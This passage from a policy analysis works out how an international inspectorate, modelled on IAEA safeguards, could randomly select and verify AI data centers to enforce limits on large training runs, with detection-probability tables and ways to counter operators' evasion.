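This assumes that small sites work alone. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. In one run, the computers synchronized only once every 38 minutes. A developer could also split a run to keep each part below a reporting limit. For example, the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, and could in theory have passed as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

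It is unclear whether training dispersed across many small sites can keep up with the most advanced models. If it can, inspectors will have to look at many more sites and add up the computing done across all of them. The State-level concept is useful here because the IAEA already uses it to consider a country's facilities together. But an AI company's sites may be in several countries, so the inspectorate would also have to add up computing by owner.

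### Why light inspection is hard to justify

The IAEA could skip most interim visits to Japan's reactors because it had already drawn the broader conclusion for the country. An AI inspectorate would begin without such a finding for any country. It would need good evidence that a country had no hidden data centers before it could skip visits there.

Very large AI data centers should be easier to find than a secret plutonium workshop. Belfield expected that the largest training site of 2030 might draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Satellites can detect the heat from such a site, but Wasil and colleagues note that a State could hide the heat by building underground, placing the site inside a power plant or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

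The IAEA has also depended heavily on others to find hidden sites. Baker's review found that tips from intelligence agencies were the main reason the IAEA investigated undeclared facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran. Inspectors would probably depend on such tips to find hidden data centers too, which would revive the dispute over whether a few governments can steer inspections toward their rivals.

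Even a well-founded finding that no undeclared data centers exist would justify only some of the reduction in inspections. Anyone who removes chips from a declared site needs another building with power, cooling and fast connections to run them. If inspectors are confident that no such building exists, they can count chips less often, as the IAEA visits spent fuel less often under integrated safeguards. But an operator can misuse chips at a declared site without another building, so the finding would not justify checking for misuse less often. In this respect the chips are more like separated plutonium, for which the IAEA kept its goal of detecting diversion within one month at Tokai even after it drew the broader conclusion.

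### The countries with the most to inspect

The United States and China are both nuclear-weapon States, so their main experience with the IAEA is offering a list of facilities from which it selects a few. Their officials would find a similar arrangement for data centers familiar, but a government could leave its most important site off the list. Lists might still be useful for a trial of inspection methods.

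Baker finds a better precedent in the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The two sides told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and admitted each other's inspectors. This shows that nuclear-weapon States will accept intrusive inspections if they are reciprocal. But the United States did not publicly accuse Russia of developing a banned missile until about five years after the work began. Inspections under the last of these treaties, New START, stopped during the pandemic, and Russia later suspended its participation.

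To persuade countries to join, Belfield would let them import advanced chips only if they meet the new agency's standards. This would put pressure on countries that need foreign chips, but little on the United States, which largely controls the supply. The pressure on China would fade as Chinese factories improve.

Daley doubts that a country would accept monitoring if it expected a small lead in AI to become a lasting advantage. If neither side is confident that a lead would last, both might want warning of what the other is doing. In Daley's outline of a monitoring deal, a joint secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories and asks for access when the evidence suggests a violation. Each request would then be close to an accusation, so the secretariat could hesitate to make one and the government receiving it could refuse. Routine visits to randomly chosen sites would avoid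 this problem because they would not imply suspicion.

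## Choosing which AI data centers to inspect in a given year

Choosing data centers at random for routine inspection requires a list of sites, a rule for drawing from it, and enough visits to create a real risk of discovery. An inspectorate could take most of the rule from the IAEA. This section works through one year of inspections to show what such a plan would catch. The figures are illustrative, and no government has proposed them.

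### How many sites there are

Nobody has a complete list of AI data centers. Epoch AI, a research organization, keeps the best public list, using satellite images, permits and company statements. At the end of November 2026, the list covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and stand close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart. An inspectorate would need a similar rule, or a company could split a large campus into several small sites on paper.

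The sites differ enormously in size. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data site by site, gives figures for some of the smaller ones.

| Site | Power for computing | Capacity in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater, Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei, China | 169 MW | 32,000 |
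| CoreWeave, Norway | 42 MW | 51,000 |
| xAI at QTS, Atlanta | 17 MW | 11,000 |

An H100 equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. The Chinese site has an estimated 213,000 chips, but they are much weaker, so the Norwegian site has more computing capacity with a quarter of the power.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the missing sites are probably below 100 megawatts. If the missing capacity uses as much power per unit of computing as the listed capacity, it uses about 18 gigawatts in total. That would be about 180 more sites averaging 100 megawatts, or 370 averaging 50.

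A list of 200 declared sites is therefore plausible only if small sites are exempt. Exempting them is risky because some could still complete large training runs. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each H100 equivalent, the Norwegian site could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 57 days. A rule that limits runs of that size would have to cover sites like it, and the list might then have 300 to 500 entries.

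The list would also go out of date quickly, and a ranking from January could be badly wrong by December. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second on November 6, at 946 megawatts. By the end of the month, the estimate was 1,246 megawatts and the site ranked first. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

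Random selection from a list of declared sites cannot pick data centers that are kept secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects that under an agreement the large clusters would be known and monitored, while covert violators might use small secret data centers.

### One year's plan

Suppose countries have declared 200 sites. Every year, the inspectorate makes a scheduled full count at each of the 20 largest, the equivalent of the IAEA's physical inventory verification. It also makes 40 surprise visits to these 20, choosing the site and date of each visit at random. It picks 36 of the other 180 sites at random and visits each once, on a random date. That makes 96 visits a year.

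Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters. This saves travel, but if inspectors visit only the 20 largest sites, the 21st becomes the obvious place for a violation. A lottery among the smaller sites adds 36 visits and gives every declared site some chance of being inspected.

For a full count, the operator's register has to match the inspectorate's, and inspectors then check a random sample of chips against it. By the IAEA's sampling formula, checking about 115 chips gives a 90% chance of noticing that 10,000 of 500,000 are missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates counting chips by their unique identifiers as feasible in less than a year.

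Each smaller site has a 36/180, or 20%, chance of a visit in a given year. If a violation continues for three years, the chance of at least one visit in that time is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Over five years, it is 67%. If five of the 180 sites violate in the same year, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them is 68%.

These are only the chances of a visit. The last two columns of the table also allow for visits that miss the violation, and assume the violation is visible all year.

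| Violation at smaller sites | At least one visit | Found, if visits are 90% reliable | Found, if visits are 50% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, one year | 20% | 18% | 10% |
| One site, three years | 49% | 45% | 27% |
| One site, five years | 67% | 63% | 41% |
| Five sites, one year | 68% | 63% | 41% |

For five sites, multiplying 68% by 50% gives 34%, which is slightly too low because inspectors may visit two or more violators and so have several chances to notice something.

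The IAEA's usual target probabilities of detection are 20%, 50% and 90%. The chance of detecting a violation at one smaller site is below 20% in the first year. With reliable visits, the chance passes 50% only if the violation lasts for years or spreads to several sites, and it never comes near 90%. The plan is also weaker than Japan's reactor lottery in that a Japanese reactor that isn't drawn still has a full inventory check that year, while 144 of the data centers would have no visit at all.

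Live video could partly fill that gap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a walkthrough in which site staff carry a camera and follow an auditor's unpredictable instructions. The auditor could name serial numbers during the call and give staff a few minutes to find each chip. If half of a site's chips were gone, checking five random serial numbers would have a 97% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. If only 5% were gone, the auditor would need to check 45 for a 90% chance. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method below a physical visit because an operator might fake the video with AI.

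They also suggest asking operators to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. That is a good test of whether chips have left the country, the main worry in export control, but it could easily miss chips that have only left the site, because an operator with a hidden data center two hours away would have time to fetch them.

### How reliable a visit would be

If 1,000 of a site's 20,000 chips are missing, inspectors need to check only 46 at random to have a 90% chance of detecting that any are missing. This calculation assumes that they can tell a real chip from a fake, which a recent criminal case suggests takes some care.

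In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald summarize the indictment, the men staged non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers for an inspection after the real servers had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

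A team that only read stickers would have passed that site however many it checked, because every sticker could have matched the register. Inspectors should therefore switch on the sampled chips and verify each one's identity using the cryptographic key inside it. This takes longer but seems manageable for a sample of 46.

When chips are misused but none are missing, even 50% may be too high, because the result depends almost entirely on what records a program leaves after it stops.

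### Violations that end before the visit

The table assumes that a violation is visible all year. Suppose instead that it is visible for 60 days at one of the smaller sites, about the time the Norwegian site would need for its 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors have a 20% chance of coming that year and a 60/365 chance of coming on one of those days:

0.20 × 60/365 = 3.3%

This is the plan's weakest point. Doubling the number of random visits would raise the chance only to 6.6%.

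At the largest sites, surprise visits are more likely to coincide with a slow violation than a fast one. With 40 surprise visits a year spread over 20 sites, a 60-day violation has about a 28% chance of coinciding with a visit. But if Colossus 2 devoted all its chips to one run, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in two days, which would reduce the chance to about 1%. Sites usually divide their chips among many jobs and customers, so a run would probably take longer, though still far less than 60 days. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on surprise visits alone to police sites of this size.

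Three practices from nuclear fuel plants would help, although each needs some adaptation.

**Daily declarations.** The operator would send a mailbox declaration every day, listing the serial numbers of chips that arrived, left or failed and summarizing what the other chips did. According to Avellar and Grunewald, US export rules already require some approved foreign data centers to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Daily declarations would leave operators far less time to alter records than twice-yearly reports do.

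The mailbox preserves the operator's claims, which may be false. Inspectors need records to compare them with, such as readings from a sealed power meter or, once the technology is ready, logs from the chips. If these records last for a year, the chance that a visit comes in time to find traces of a 60-day run rises from 3.3% to about 20%. Even power readings alone could contradict a claim that half the site was idle.

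**Holding periods.** Requiring chips to stay at a site for a minimum period, as Baker proposed, will do little if inspectors rarely visit the site, unless the period is unreasonably long. In the enrichment-plant plans of Boyer and colleagues, the number of visits per year multiplied by the holding period in days was nearly 200. For a smaller data center with a 20% chance of a visit in a given year and a 14-day holding period, the product is 2.8, and the chance that a visit falls within any given holding period is less than 1%.

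A better use of the 14 days would be to give inspectors time to travel. An operator might declare that it will move 5,000 chips, and the inspectorate would then decide at random whether to send a team before the chips leave. It might check one large shipment in ten, in addition to the yearly draw, and look for the same serial numbers at the destination. The waiting period would disrupt operations less than it does at a fuel plant, since chips can keep working until the day they leave.

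Failed chips need an exception. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at one American computing center in which staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, staff at a site with 50,000 chips would replace 225 a year, or four or five a week. The operator could keep the failed chips in a sealed cage until the next inspection.

A company with several data centers could lend chips to whichever one inspectors are about to visit. Companies have considerable opportunity to do this because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The inspectorate could therefore randomly select groups of three sites with the same owner and visit all three on the same day. Twelve groups would use all 36 visits, and each site would still have a 20% chance of being visited.

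The drawback is that inspectors would then make visits on only 12 dates a year instead of 36. It may be enough to visit one site and hold video checks at the other two within the same hour. Cameras at the gates would also help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a data center as feasible within two years.

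### Drawing more than once a year

If the inspectorate draws all 36 sites in January and visits each once, a site visited in February will not be inspected again until the next January. A State that can wait for inspectors to leave would take advantage of this. The inspectorate can fix this by holding several smaller draws during the year and including every site in each one, even those already visited.

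With four quarterly draws of nine sites from all 180, each site has a 5% chance per quarter. The chance of at least one visit in the year is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

This is slightly below 20% because inspectors will typically visit two or three sites more than once, so the 36 visits will reach about 33 different sites. In exchange, a site visited in the first quarter still has a 14% chance of another visit before the year ends.

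More frequent draws cost almost nothing further.

| Draws a year | Sites in each draw | Chance of a visit in the year | Longest safe period after a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 20.0% | A year |
| 4 | 9 | 18.5% | Three months |
| 12 | 3 | 18.3% | One month |
| 36 | 1 | 18.2% | About ten days |

Monthly draws seem better than quarterly ones, though quarterly draws are convenient for planning travel and the inspectorate could update its list of sites at the same time. With quarterly draws, a site visited in the first days of a quarter would be safe from another visit for almost three months, long enough for the 57-day run at the Norwegian site. Monthly draws shorten the safe period to less than the run would take, and they lower the yearly chance by another 0.2 percentage points.

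Even with monthly draws, inspectors have about a 3% chance of catching a 60-day violation in progress. Redrawing means a data center can't count on a safe period after a visit, but the gaps between visits are still long, and only lasting records can let inspectors check what happened during them.

### Where judgment comes in

Officials who choose sites by lottery must still judge risk, but they can do it when they set the rules of the draw, before they know which sites will be picked. They have to decide which sites are large enough to declare, how many belong in the top group, and whether all the others should have the same chance of being picked.

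The 180 smaller sites would include some with 50,000 H100 equivalents and some with 10,000. The inspectorate could divide them into 60 medium sites, each with a 40% chance of inspection that year, and 120 small sites, each with a 10% chance. This would still take 24 + 12 = 36 visits. It would put more effort into the sites where a violation would take less time, but it would make the small sites more attractive to a State that is in no hurry. Every site should keep some chance of inspection, however harmless it looks.

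The inspectorate should list in advance the factors that may change a site's chance of being inspected, as the IAEA does with its six State-specific factors. The list could reasonably include computing capacity, fast connections to other sites, late or inconsistent declarations, and the operator's acceptance of sealed meters, but not a country's foreign policy. Operators would then have a reason to accept better instruments, because doing so would lower their chance of a visit.

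Tips and unresolved discrepancies should be handled separately from the random draw. If officials could add a suspected site to the draw, people would stop trusting it, and every selected site would look like a suspect. It would be better to reserve about ten visits a year for these cases and say openly that those visits are not random.

### A public rule and a secret draw

A lottery allows more openness than the IAEA's internal plans do. The inspectorate could publish the groups, the chances of selection and the list of factors, because an operator who knows that its site has a 20% chance of selection still does not know when to hide anything. The inspectorate would have to keep secret only the names of the selected sites and the inspection dates.

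Governments might still suspect that officials had picked the sites and called it chance. A standard cryptographic method would deal with that:

1. Before each draw, the inspectorate chooses a secret number and publishes a short code computed from it. Nobody can work back from the code to the number, and the inspectorate cannot change the number without the code ceasing to match.
2. The member governments then produce a public random number, for example by rolling dice at a meeting.
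3. A published formula combines both numbers into the list of sites and dates. Only the inspectorate can calculate it, because only the inspectorate has the secret number.
4. After the last visit from that draw, the inspectorate reveals its number, and anyone can check that the list was correct.

The inspectorate cannot rig this draw, because it has to fix its secret number before the dice are rolled, and a government cannot predict the result. The secret number would need good protection, because anyone who stole it could work out the whole list of selected sites. Holding the draw monthly limits what a thief could learn to three of the smaller sites.

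How much notice inspectors can practically give depends on how quickly an operator could change what they will see. A week's notice, the IAEA's standard, would give a company time to truck in chips from another site. Two hours' notice, as used for the cascade halls of enrichment plants, is probably short enough to prevent this at most sites and long enough for the operator to find an escort and deal with safety rules. The operator should stop all chip movements once the notice arrives, and cameras at the exits should record whether it does. If the concern is a forbidden program, it hardly matters whether inspectors give two hours' notice or none.

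A request for paperwork could alert the company to a visit much earlier. Avellar and Grunewald want the company to supply its inventory, its floor plan and the names of its representatives before an inspection, so that inspectors can prepare and spot impostors. To make surprise visits, the inspectorate would have to keep current copies of these documents from every site all year.

### Whether so few visits would deter anyone

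A skeptic could fairly say that a 20% chance of a visit, or 3% for a short violation, will not stop a determined government. Suppose that a violator gains G if nobody notices and loses L if somebody does. Inspection deters only if

L/G > (1 − p)/p

where p is the chance of detection. At 18%, the loss has to be about 4.6 times the gain. At 3.3%, it has to be 29 times the gain. A government that expects a decisive advantage from one training run, and at worst a diplomatic protest, would not be put off by either.

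But the number of visits could rise considerably. If a full count takes 50 person-days and every other visit takes eight, the plan needs about 1,600 person-days a year. The IAEA's inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. Visiting 100 of the 180 smaller sites instead of 36 would add about 500 person-days and, if visits are 90% reliable, raise the chance of finding a lasting violation at a given smaller site to 50%, the IAEA's middle level. If the list grew to 470 sites, the inspectorate would need 90 visits to keep a 20% chance of visiting each site outside the top 20.

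A much stricter approach is to keep inspectors at the sites continuously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters use their chips. If that could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, with inspectors or other approved means used to confirm that they stayed off. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, so 200 sites would need around 1,000 inspectors, nearly four times as many as the IAEA has.

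If inspectors were stationed only at the 20 largest sites, 100 would be enough. Stationing them there is probably worth more than additional surprise visits, because these sites can finish a run quickly. The inspectors would still need instruments, since a person in a server room cannot see what the chips are computing.

### Trade secrets

Counting chips reveals little sensitive information. Inspectors would see serial numbers, racks and the layout of the halls, and Epoch AI already publishes the location and approximate capacity of many large sites without entering them. Inspectors could follow a fixed route, as they can in an enrichment plant's cascade hall, and photograph only the serial numbers they check.

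Records of how a data center is used are far more sensitive. Epoch AI notes that even who rents a data center, and how much of it, is often secret. A company would resist sending such details to an international office every day. Baker and colleagues also warn that careless verification could compromise sensitive information.

The operator could keep each day's detailed log on site and send the mailbox only a short code computed from it, which would no longer match if anyone altered the log. During a visit, inspectors would pick ten days at random from the past year and read those logs in the building. If a forbidden run had lasted 60 days, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of the ten days fell within it. The operator would have shown inspectors less than 3% of the year's logs. Inspectors would still have to recognize the run in the log, and the log would have to come from equipment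 that the operator cannot control.

### Equal treatment of countries

The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list are all in the United States. If the country had 15 of the top 20 sites and half of the other 180, it could expect 15 full counts, 30 surprise visits and 18 random ones, or 63 of the 96 visits. If American officials called this discrimination, inspectors could reply that, as with Japan's reactors, every site of the same kind has the same chance of being inspected.

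A country with a single smaller site has about a one-in-three chance of no visit in five years, which its rivals may not like. Guaranteeing a count at the largest site in each country would require a limited number of visits and ensure that every member is inspected.

The harder argument will be over how to measure size. The Alibaba site in Zhangbei ranks far above CoreWeave's site in Norway by electric power, but below it by computing capacity. Countries with less efficient chips will want to rank by capacity because that moves their sites down the list. Capacity is the better measure of how fast a site could break a limit on training, but it is harder to verify from outside. Governments should choose the measure before anyone has calculated whose sites would be in the top 20.
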